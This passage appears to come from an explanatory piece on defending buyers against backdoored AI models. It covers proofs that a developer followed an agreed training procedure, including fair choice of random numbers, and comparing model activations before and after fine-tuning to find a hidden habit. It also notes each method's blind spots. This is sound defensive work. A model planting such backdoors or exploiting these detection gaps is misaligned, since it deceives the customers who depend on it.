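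Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a related safeguard, in which the developer proves that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the developer of their undetectable networks cheats only in choosing those. The customer could supply the numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only if the customer knows the right procedure, and a customer who relies on the developer to design the training usually doesn't. The proof doesn't show that the training data was harmless, either.

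Developers who publish weights often keep the training record private. But if a seller has fine-tuned a public model and published the result, a buyer can compare the two versions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. If the data were about refunds, the buyer would know to test orders with refunds. The comparison can't reveal a habit that the public model already had, because both versions would share it.
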